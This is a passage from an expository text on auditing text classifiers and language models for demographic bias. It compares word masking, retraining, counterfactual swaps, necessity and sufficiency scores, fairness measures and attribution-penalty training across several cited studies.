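Masking a word at test time shows whether an existing classifier uses it, while retraining shows what a classifier would learn without the word. The two can give very different results. Suppose a hiring classifier relies heavily on "she", but "netball" and "sorority" carry the same information in its training data. Masking "she" will change many predictions, but a classifier retrained without "she" may learn to use the other words and make the same predictions as the original.

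Garg and colleagues tried a form of retraining that they call blindness. They replaced all 35 identity words with one symbol, both in training and in use, so the classifier could tell that a comment mentioned an identity but not which one. The gap for those words necessarily fell from 0.140 to zero, so the new classifier would get a perfect score on an audit that used only those words. For identity words that were not on the list, the gap barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.090.

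Retraining can also help to locate the source of a bias. Jentzsch and Turan removed gendered words from the film reviews used to train their classifiers, or included a male and a female version of every review. Neither change had much effect on the difference between the classifiers' ratings of male and female versions. They conclude that the bias came mostly from the public BERT models, which had already learned from books and Wikipedia. Masking words at test time could not have shown this, because it measures the combined result of all the training.

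### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues' two scores for each word are necessity (whether the prediction needs the word) and sufficiency (whether the word is enough to produce it). For a word *w* in a text that a classifier labels hateful, and considering only texts similar to it,

necessity = probability that replacing *w* changes the label, given that the text contains *w* and has the label "hateful"

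sufficiency = probability that inserting *w* changes the label to "hateful", given that the text lacks *w* and has the label "not hateful"

In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, since merely mentioning women is not hateful.

Balkır and colleagues estimate a word's necessity by removing it along with a random selection of other words and having a language model fill the gaps. For sufficiency, they keep the word and replace a random selection of the rest. The language model was trained on about 130,000 harmless posts, so it is unlikely to add hateful phrases. Each score for a word uses about 100 altered texts. For necessity, texts with more changed words count for less.

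They applied this method to six BERT classifiers, which had learned from three datasets, named here after their first authors. For each dataset, one classifier had learned to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general. The researchers measured sufficiency on openly hateful sentences, then counted how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same group, such as "I live with two Muslims":

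| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

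Sufficiency is closely correlated with these false alarms. Most of the classifiers had learned to treat the word "Muslims" as nearly sufficient to label a sentence hate speech, so they flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims.

Low necessity is associated with a different error, flagging hostile language regardless of its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It flagged 72% of sentences like "You make me sick" and 37% of complaints about objects, such as cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier had necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged none of these sentences.

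The evidence for necessity is weaker. An abuse classifier is arguably right to flag "You make me sick", though the test counts doing so as an error. Two of the abuse classifiers had almost the same necessity scores, about 0.82 for both words, but one flagged 28% of the abuse aimed at individuals and the other flagged 61%.

Necessity also depends more than sufficiency does on how the auditor removes the word. When Balkır and colleagues used masks instead of new text, the necessity of "women" for the Founta hate classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.53, while its sufficiency hardly changed. One likely reason is that new text often gives "I hate" a harmless object, whereas a mask leaves the object unspecified. The classifiers differed in much the same way with both methods, so masks may be good enough for comparing them.

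The two scores also diverge in more recent models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors and to name the three client details that most influenced each choice. Each client profile had 18 details, including age. The researchers measured a detail's necessity by changing it alone, and its sufficiency by hiding the other 17. They ranked the three named details by each score. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with average correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model.

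The measured effect also depends on how much the replacement differs from the original. Pawar and colleagues usually replaced a detail with the most different value available. When they used the most similar value instead, the model changed its choice less often. An auditor who replaces "elderly" with "middle-aged" should therefore expect a smaller effect than one who replaces it with "teenage", and neither result is the true effect of age.

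### When one listed word backs up another

A word can be sufficient without being necessary if another word in the text would produce the same prediction. In this invented example, a classifier gives a text a 0.80 probability of being hateful if it contains "Muslims", "Islam" or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither. The text is "Many Muslims in our town teach classes about Islam."

| Change to the text | Probability of "hateful" | Drop |
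|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Delete "Muslims" | 0.80 | 0 |
| Delete "Islam" | 0.80 | 0 |
| Delete both | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Swap "Muslims" for "Christians" | 0.80 | 0 |
| Swap both, for "Christians" and "Christianity" | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If the auditor keeps "Muslims" and replaces everything else with harmless text, the probability stays at 0.80, so the word is sufficient. But occlusion gives both words a score of zero, so combining their scores can't show that the classifier relies on them. Shapley values would give each word 0.35. Balkır and colleagues' necessity score would also be above zero, because some of their altered texts replace both words at once.

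This problem is common because most biographies contain several pronouns. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification (2022)* notes that earlier tests used mainly short texts or texts with only one sensitive word, and proposes changing all the sensitive words together. Jentzsch and Turan do this for film reviews, but the results depend on how complete the list is. Their shortest list contains only five pairs of pronouns, so a changed review can refer to an "actress" as "he".

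### "Old" and "young" in sentiment analysis

In an early test of age bias, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young". For example, they changed "old people" to "young people" in "It also upsets me when I realize that society expects this from old people". They ran both versions of each sentence through 15 sentiment tools popular at the time.

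In the headline result, sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to get a positive score than a neutral one. This figure applies only to tools that add up scores from a word list and whose developers had not validated them on social media. For tools that learn from labelled examples, the regression multiplies the 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or practically no difference. When Díaz and colleagues analysed each tool separately, 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to give the "young" sentences a positive score.

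They also trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on more than a million tweets. Replacing "old" with "young" raised the average probability it assigned to "positive" by 0.067. After they removed the 13,781 tweets that contained either word and retrained it, the difference was 0.006 and no longer significant.

This worked much better than Jentzsch and Turan's attempt with gender, probably because of the type of classifier. A bag-of-words classifier learns nothing about a word that is missing from its training data, so swapping two such words can't affect its output. BERT, however, learns about "old" and "young" during pretraining, before it is trained to recognise sentiment.

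In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) tested 14 widely downloaded sentiment models. They had a language model write test sentences and produce versions about teenagers, middle-aged people and elderly people. A sentiment model failed a test if its scores for any two versions differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all models and tests, the failure rate for age was 11%.

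That rate was nearly the same as for race (11.2%) and higher than for gender (5.8%), but the comparison is not quite fair because the gender tests compared two versions of a sentence, the age tests three and the race tests five. More versions give more pairs, and so more chances for one pair to differ by over 0.2. The choice of sentences also matters, since two older collections of age tests gave failure rates of 4% and 13%. The 11% figure also doesn't show whether sentences about elderly people still get lower scores, because it counts differences in either direction.

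In Pawar and colleagues' study, age was among the details that most influenced the choice of advisor. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the advisors' descriptions stated which generation of clients they aimed to serve.

### Swaps that change the meaning

A swap score is evidence of bias only if both versions should get the same label. People use "That's so gay" as an insult but not "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier should treat the two differently. Garg and colleagues, who give this example, call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

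Training a classifier to ignore identity words can make it worse when those words affect the correct label. Garg and colleagues trained one to give nearly the same output whichever identity word a comment contained. Among comments with identity words, it caught 20 toxic ones that the original classifier had missed, but missed 83 that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of those 83, changing the identity word could change the correct label.

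To avoid most such pairs, Garg and colleagues concentrate on comments that people had labelled harmless, since a harmless comment usually stays harmless after a swap. One exception is "Black power", a civil rights slogan that becomes a white supremacist slogan when "Black" is replaced with "white".

When a language model swaps the group named in a text, it can change other details too. In one of Kardkovács and colleagues' tests, a young Christian trains for a basketball tournament, but the event becomes the Maccabiah Games in the Jewish version and a kabaddi tournament in the Muslim version. Any difference in sentiment could therefore come from the sporting event rather than the religion. Automatic checks rejected 17.6% of their test cases, and the researchers removed another 635 by hand.

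Díaz and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested for subtler age bias. They used word embeddings to find an "older" and a "younger" version of 500 common adjectives and put these into sentences. The sentiment tools scored the "younger" versions more positively. But for "stubborn", one embedding gave "obstinate" as the older version and "courageous" as the younger. A sentiment tool should score "courageous" more positively, so the result reflects the embeddings more than the tools.

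Swapping age words causes a further problem because much else in a text depends on a person's age. If "The elderly man has been retired for ten years" is changed to describe a teenager, the result is absurd. An auditor can deal with most of these cases by reading a sample of swapped sentences and removing those that make no sense or need a different label.

### Why text about White people can look disfavoured

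Even a sensible swap can produce a misleading result if one version is much less common than the other. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, using templates, or sentences with a blank for the group. They filled the blanks with adjectives for six racial groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. One collection of templates contained general statements, another described occupations, and the third described people in favourable, neutral or unfavourable terms.

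The researchers trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, training each model five times. They then compared each group's error rate with the average:

gap for a group = error rate for that group − mean error rate of the six groups

They calculated this gap for sentences that a model wrongly labelled negative, and again for sentences it wrongly labelled positive. A group looks disfavoured if the first gap is above zero and the second is below zero.

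Most models seemed to disfavour White people in this sense on the general statements. Every model was also significantly less likely to wrongly label sentences about White people as positive, for both the general statements and the occupations. The third collection showed a similar but weaker pattern. Text about African Americans often had gaps in the same direction, as people would expect from a biased model.

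The size of the differences varied a lot. The table shows the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, averaged over the three collections, for four of the models:

| Model | Wrongly labelled negative | Wrongly labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.207 | 0.143 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.198 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.032 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.020 | 0.089 |

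Across all the fine-tuned models and collections, White was the highest or lowest group 58% of the time for the first kind of error and 100% of the time for the second. If the six groups were interchangeable, each would be the highest or lowest a third of the time. The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked models for the sentiment of the general statements without training them on the task.

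Kohankhaki and colleagues think the cause is what linguists call markedness. American writers often mention that a president or a chief executive is Black, but rarely that one is White, because readers assume it. The sentence "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" is therefore unusual, so the models may handle it badly. Sentences about men and heterosexual people, whose gender or sexuality writers also tend to leave unstated, showed similar gaps.

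This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would require training a language model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently, which would be very expensive. Some of the gap may have other causes. One template was "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage", and "White heritage" has associations with white nationalism that "Asian heritage" lacks. Those associations can't explain the results for cartoonists and other occupations, but if people mostly write "White" when discussing racial conflict, models could also learn to associate the word itself with unpleasant subjects, which might explain them.

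On any of these explanations, the models respond to the word "White". This doesn't show that they treat White people badly, since most text about White people doesn't contain the word. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a White CEO" with both "a CEO" and "a Black CEO". An auditor could then see how much of the effect comes from mentioning race at all.

### What swaps and importance scores can establish

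With gradients, LIME or SHAP, an auditor has to check whether the scores accurately reflect what the classifier relies on. Swapping words avoids this problem because the auditor can compare the classifier's outputs for the two texts directly. If a classifier selects an application for interview under the name Greg but rejects the same application under the name Jamal, the auditor knows the name changed the decision without having to examine the network. The swap doesn't show why the name mattered, which could be because of race, class or how rare the name is.

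Balkır and colleagues' comparison with SHAP and LIME shows that a single importance score can hide a difference in behaviour. SHAP gave "Muslims" an average importance of 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson abuse classifier, but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson one flagged 22%. LIME gave the word a score of almost zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78%. However, these averages came from hateful sentences. SHAP might well have revealed the difference if the researchers had applied it to the harmless sentences that the classifiers flagged.

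Swaps can also miss reliance that deletion would detect. After Garg and colleagues replaced the identity words with one symbol, their classifier gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a 61% probability of being toxic. The swap score is zero, but the classifier flags both harmless sentences, apparently because each mentions an identity. Deletion scores, by contrast, can be high even when men and women get the same result, because a classifier may rely on "she" and "he" to the same extent and in the same direction.

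An importance method scores every word in a text, so it can flag a proxy that nobody thought to list. Swaps test only the words that the auditor chooses, and each word needs a suitable counterpart. The obvious counterpart of "husband" is "wife", but "elderly" has several and "Ramadan" has none that fits every sentence. An auditor might therefore use importance scores to find suspicious words, then swap them to check whether they affect decisions.

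Swaps are especially useful for models that write out their reasoning, because they also measure any influence that passes through the reasoning. Asking the model what influenced it is a poor substitute. In 58% of the advisor recommendations that Pawar and colleagues studied, the model left out of its top three at least one detail with a higher necessity score than one it included.

An auditor should also run the unchanged text through such a model several times. If the model picks a different advisor in 15% of repeat runs with the same client profile, and in 20% of runs after the client's age changes, most of that 20% is variation between runs rather than an effect of age.

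## Whether reliance on listed words means unfair treatment

Suppose an auditor uses a sound word list to show that a classifier relies on "she". To conclude that the classifier is biased, the auditor must also assume that using the word is unfair in this task. That assumption is reasonable for a program that selects job applicants, but often wrong for one that detects sexist comments.

### Fair process and fair outcomes

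People who call a decision unfair may object to the process behind it or to its outcome. Process fairness concerns which inputs a decision depends on and how they affect it, and a reliance score measures part of this. Outcome fairness concerns who gets jobs, whose comments a website removes, and who suffers from errors.

Most early research on fair algorithms looked at outcomes. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed that researchers also consider how decisions are made. One reason to do so is that a program can wrong people even when outcomes are equal between groups, as when it rejects ten women for being women and ten men for being men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a related distinction between being treated as well as other people and being treated as one should be.

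*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a finding from legal, medical and economic settings that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair. An auditor can also examine the process behind a single decision without knowing what the right decision was, whereas comparing error rates requires knowing the right decisions for many people in each group.

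A model can produce equal outcomes because a bias in its process offsets an opposite bias in its data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained models on one synthetic and six real datasets. They judged the process by whether similar people from two groups got similar importance scores, and the outcome by whether the groups got favourable decisions equally often. When the data favoured one group, training for equal outcomes produced a model whose process favoured the other, which a check of outcomes alone would have missed.

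Judging the process requires a view about which inputs are acceptable. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of research on public opinion, people cared most about whether an input was relevant, reliable and a cause of the predicted outcome. They considered it more unfair to use race or political affiliation than age or health. These opinions are about inputs in general, and a reliance score can help to show what a particular model does with an input.

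A process can ignore group membership and still harm a group, which is the best argument for measuring outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend without taking gender into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a seven were about as likely to reoffend as men with a five. A judge who relied on the score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

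Another of their examples is the Duke Power Company, which from 1955 required a high school diploma for promotion. This left very few Black employees eligible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well, and that the rule was illegal whatever the company's motive. The rule didn't mention race, so a list of racial words would not have detected the problem.

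But unequal outcomes don't always show that a classifier is at fault. Suppose that a toxicity classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and that it removes every comment with a probability above 50%. In this invented example, the two groups are the subjects of the comments:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with a 60% probability of being toxic | 50 | 10 |
| Comments with a 10% probability | 50 | 90 |
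| Harmless comments | 65 | 85 |
| Harmless comments removed | 20 (31%) | 4 (5%) |

The classifier applies the same standard to both groups, but the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags) is six times as high for group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that such gaps arise whenever the distribution of risk differs enough between groups. A developer would have to use a different cutoff for each group to equalise the rates. The gap still matters to people who want to discuss group A, since they lose more harmless comments. But the remedy may be a more informative classifier rather than a change in how it treats words that name groups.

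### Three tasks

Whether a high reliance score is a problem depends on what the classifier is for.

For most jobs, an applicant's gender has no bearing on how well they would do the work. If a classifier rejects an application but accepts it when "she" is replaced with "he", an auditor can object without statistics on who was hired. But a word list can also match relevant words. For example, it could match "women" in "ran a support group for women", which is useful experience for someone applying to work at a women's refuge.

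A low score for reliance on listed words doesn't show that a classifier treats people fairly. Under US guidelines on employee selection, the selection rate for any racial, ethnic or gender group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a program invites 50% of men and 30% of women to interview, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold even if no listed word has any effect.

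A classifier can't recognise "women are too emotional to lead" as sexist without using the word "women". Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied the effects of training that encourages classifiers to use such words. They added training examples in which someone had made a sexist tweet harmless with as few changes as possible, often by changing a gendered word. Earlier research had found that this kind of training makes classifiers rely more on gendered words.

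They then tested BERT on other tweets that contained gender words:

| Training data | Sexist tweets missed | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets only | 64% | 16% |
| Original and edited tweets | 33% | 37% |

The second classifier caught far more sexist tweets but also wrongly flagged far more tweets that weren't sexist. An auditor who preferred whichever classifier relied less on gender words would probably choose the first, which missed nearly two thirds of the sexist tweets. Which classifier is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrongly flagged tweet may well be a woman's account of sexism she has experienced.

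The trade-off can be avoided. For hate speech, the same kind of training reduced both errors on HateCheck, a set of test sentences. BERT's misses fell from 35% to 13%, and its false alarms from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues suggest this happened because many of the edits to hateful posts changed emotional words instead of identity words, which helped the classifier recognise sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. A good classifier needs to use the word "Muslims" together with the rest of the sentence.

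A classifier might read emergency department notes to predict which patients are having a heart attack. Chest pain is much more likely to mean a heart attack in a 78-year-old than in a 19-year-old, so changing the age in a note should change the prediction. A score of zero for age words would suggest that the classifier was not using relevant evidence.

Using age can still be unfair if the classifier learned from biased decisions. Suppose it learned to predict which patients doctors had sent for further tests, and doctors had too often dismissed older patients' symptoms as normal ageing. The classifier would learn to dismiss those symptoms too. The reliance score for "elderly" could be the same whether the use of age was fair or unfair. To tell the difference, the auditor would have to find out which patients really had heart attacks and compare the share the classifier missed in each age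 group.

A medical classifier may not need every demographic word. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) removed gendered language from two collections of patient notes, and found that removing a low to medium amount hardly affected how well classifiers recognised health conditions. If developers use a word because they think it improves accuracy, they can test this by training the classifier without it. They should check each group separately, because a word that makes little difference on average may matter a lot for a small group. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) points out that information about protected groups also makes such checks possible.

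### Measuring unfairness in hate speech detection

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reliance scores reveal unfairness. Their score for a text is the largest importance among its listed words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, to label online comments from two collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, as toxic or not. They also prompted three language models to label the comments: Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and two versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion.

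The researchers took their word lists partly from Caliskan and colleagues and partly from later research on stereotypes. The full gender list has 222 words for each gender. They tested each model in its ordinary form and after several attempts to make it fairer, such as balancing the training data or telling a language model not to rely on stereotypes.

They measured fairness in two ways. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen label for a comment *x*, then

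individual unfairness(*x*) = |*f*(*x*) − mean of *f*(*x*′)|

where each *x*′ is the same comment with its listed words replaced by those for another group, and the mean is over all the other groups. For Black and white people, this is simply the size of the change after one swap.

With three religions, changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Christians a 0.60 probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 0.80 when it is about Muslims and 0.40 when it is about Jews. The mean of the last two is 0.60, the same as the original probability, so the individual unfairness is zero. Garg and colleagues' gap, which takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, would be 0.20.

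The other measure compares how well a model does for different groups:

group disparity = Σ |*m*(*g*) − *m̄*|

where *m*(*g*) is the model's accuracy or error rate on comments about group *g*, *m̄* is the mean over the groups, and the sum runs over the groups. With two groups, this equals the difference between them. If a model misses 30% of the toxic comments about one group and 20% of those about the other, the mean is 25%, and the disparity is 5 + 5, or 10 percentage points. With three groups, the sum can be up to a third larger than the gap between the best and worst group, so the figures for religion aren't directly comparable with those for race.

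The two measures can move in opposite directions. One attempt to make BERT fairer was to train it on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped. These are the results for race on Civil Comments, with individual unfairness and disparities in percentage points:

| | Ordinary BERT | Trained with swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.2 | 0.5 |
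| Disparity in false positive rates | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Disparity in false negative rates (toxic comments missed) | 10.0 | 18.5 |

After the extra training, swapping the group hardly affected BERT's predictions, but the differences in its error rates grew. The swapped copies differed from the originals only in the listed words, while real comments about Black people and white people differ in many other ways. A classifier can therefore make almost the same predictions when "Black" is swapped for "white" and still have very different error rates on real comments that contain each word.

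### How well reliance scores find unfair predictions

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the predictions with high reliance scores were also the ones with high individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each group and predicted label, for example comments about Black people that a model labelled toxic, and averaged the absolute values. These are most of the results for race on Civil Comments:

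| Importance method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
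| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best reliance scores are clearly informative for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, even a correlation of 0.32 means the score accounts for only about 10% of the variation in individual unfairness. Such a score can help an auditor decide which predictions to check first, but it will often be wrong about a particular comment.

The choice of method matters, since gradients did well with the L2 norm but had almost no value with the mean. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of determining whether a word raises or lowers a prediction. Individual unfairness has no direction, so a score that ignores direction has an advantage. For example, if a word adds 0.10 to the prediction for one comment and subtracts 0.10 from the prediction for another, a signed score treats the two comments as opposites, even though both predictions change by the same amount after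 a swap.

More faithful methods did not always correlate more strongly with individual unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients with the mean did better than gradients with the L2 norm in Wang and colleagues' masking test of faithfulness, but its correlation with individual unfairness was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for gradients with the L2 norm. For BERT, the most faithful method was DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the network's layers. Its correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.62 for attention, one of the less faithful methods.

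The faithfulness test covers every word in a comment, while a reliance score uses only the listed ones. The test also measures how a prediction changes when a word is removed, whereas individual unfairness measures how it changes when one group is replaced with another. An auditor who wants to find predictions that change with the group should therefore test how well each method finds them, rather than choose the one with the best faithfulness results.

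### Comparison with language models and people as judges

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be simpler than calculating importance scores. Wang and colleagues tried this with 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race. They asked both Qwen3-4B and the larger model GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each answer. They also asked the models to name the five words that mattered most, and counted a prediction as biased if a listed word was among them. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest reliance scores, calculated using gradients with the L2 norm.

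| How predictions were flagged | Number flagged | Average individual unfairness, flagged | Average individual unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Highest reliance scores | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

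Qwen3-4B rarely labelled its own predictions as biased, and the few it did label were among the least affected by a swap. The reliance scores separated the predictions much better than either model did. However, the direct question was about stereotypes and bias, and a reasonable answer need not cover whether a swap would change the probability by a few points. Both models are also much weaker than the best current ones, which might do better.

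In a small study, annotators used importance scores to rate how far each of 48 correct predictions seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw absolute occlusion scores, and 0.12 when they saw input times gradient with the L2 norm. The annotators had found the latter easier to interpret, so clearer explanations don't necessarily help people judge unfairness better.

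### Why some of the agreement is built in

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues calculate both quantities from a model's response to the same listed words. The connection is easiest to see with deletion. Suppose that a comment contains one listed word, "Black". Let *D* be the change in probability from deleting it, and *D*′ the change from deleting "white" in the swapped version. Both deletions leave the same text, so

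change after the swap = *D* − *D*′

The deletion score is therefore one of the two parts of the swap score. If *D* and *D*′ had equal variance across comments and were uncorrelated, the correlation between *D* and *D* − *D*′ would be 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71, simply because *D* is part of both quantities. This figure isn't an exact benchmark for the table, since individual unfairness is an absolute value, but some correlation should be expected.

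Gradients and attention don't use the text with the word deleted, so this equation doesn't apply to them directly, but they still measure sensitivity to the words that the swap replaces. Wang and colleagues reduced the overlap between the two measures by calculating the reliance scores from only five pronouns, while still using the full gender list for individual unfairness. The correlations hardly changed. This is reassuring for auditors with incomplete lists, but the pronouns are on both lists and are probably among the most common matches.

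The experiment shows that some importance methods can predict the result of a swap, but not that the predictions they pick out are unfair in any other sense. Individual unfairness also counts a change in prediction as bias when the swap alters the meaning of the text, as with "That's so gay", although leaving out slurs reduced this problem.

Swapping listed words for their counterparts and rerunning the classifier is a simpler way to find which predictions change. This takes one extra run for each alternative group, while occlusion takes one for every word in the text. Reliance scores remain useful for words without a good counterpart.

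### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether reliance scores could identify the fairest of several classifiers. For BERT, the candidates were the ordinary version and six versions that they had tried to make fairer. For each language model, the candidates were four different prompts. They calculated each candidate's average absolute reliance score on a validation set (comments set aside for choosing between candidates), with 500 comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion. They then ranked the candidates by this score and compared the ranking with the candidates' average individual unfairness on a separate test set.

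Some importance methods ranked the candidates well for one kind of bias, but none did so consistently. Calculating individual unfairness directly on the validation set worked better. It ranked the language models' prompts perfectly on Civil Comments, although this is less impressive because there were only four prompts to rank. It was also better at identifying the fairest candidate and usually took less computation.

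A score can be useful for comparing comments within one model but not for comparing models, because models differ in how strongly they respond to words in general. Suppose one classifier has large gradients for every word and another has small ones. The first will have higher reliance scores for "Black" and "white" even if it treats them alike. Within either classifier, an unusually high score may still indicate that swapping one word for the other would affect the prediction for that comment. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that attempts to make a model fairer also change its importance scores.

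They also tried to predict which candidates would have the smallest group disparities. Neither reliance scores nor disparities measured on the validation set predicted this better than chance. Group disparities may therefore be too unstable to estimate from a few hundred comments. An auditor who cares about unequal error rates needs a large labelled sample and cannot use a reliance score instead.

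### Training a classifier to rely less on identity words

If a high score reveals a problem, developers might be able to fix it by training the classifier to have a lower one. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, did this for toxicity detection. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss normally measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and they added a penalty:

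loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

where *a*ᵢ is the importance of word *i* according to integrated gradients, *t*ᵢ is the importance that the developer wants it to have, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For words like "gay" and "lesbian", the target was zero. Other words added nothing to the penalty.

After ordinary training on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a small network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. When trained with the penalty, it gave both about 14%. The differences in error rates between identity words also almost disappeared on artificial sentences such as "Being gay is wonderful".

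On real comments that contained identity words, the effect was much smaller. The table also includes a network trained with every identity word replaced by one symbol, the method that Garg and colleagues call blindness. The percentages are shares of all the comments with identity words:

| Training | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% | 5.7% |
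| Penalty on importance | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Identity words replaced | 0.8% | 8.1% |

The penalty reduced false alarms as much as replacing the words did, and hardly increased the number of toxic comments that the network missed. Replacing the words removes information that is sometimes needed to classify a comment correctly, whereas the penalty only reduces how much the network relies on it.

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to BERT, with a penalty better suited to hate speech. It measured each word's importance using Sampling and Occlusion, which masks the word and averages the effect over many versions of the text with different neighbouring words. A word gets a high score if it makes the text seem hateful to the classifier whatever surrounds it. Penalising that score still lets the classifier respond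 to "Muslims" in combination with particular other words.

Their list had 25 group identifiers, which they chose from the most influential words in a simpler classifier. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and tested it on other Gab posts. To measure false alarms, they also ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers, on the assumption that none of the articles was hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiment:

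| Training | Articles wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Articles wrongly flagged, repeat | Hateful posts caught, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 67% | 30% | 58% |
| Identifiers removed | 10% | 60% | 16% | 56% |
| Weak penalty | 17% | 69% | 25% | 66% |
| Strong penalty | 10% | 69% | – | – |

In the original experiment, the strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as removing the identifiers, and the classifier still caught as many hateful posts as before. But it flagged more harmless Gab posts, so its precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) fell from 70% to 64%. The repeat gave worse results overall but a similar pattern for the weak penalty.

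The evidence is less consistent for classifiers trained on a second source of data, the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Kennedy and colleagues found that the strong penalty reduced the share of articles wrongly flagged from 7.7% to 4.6%. When Purohit and colleagues repeated the experiment, that share rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%. They nevertheless list the improvement on Stormfront among the claims they reproduced. The results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so neither change is very reliable.

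Wang and colleagues tested penalties based on many importance methods, and chose the strength of each penalty by balancing accuracy against fairness on the validation set. The penalties most consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates, which fell for race, gender and religion. They also reduced individual unfairness for race and the disparity in accuracy for gender, usually with little loss of accuracy.

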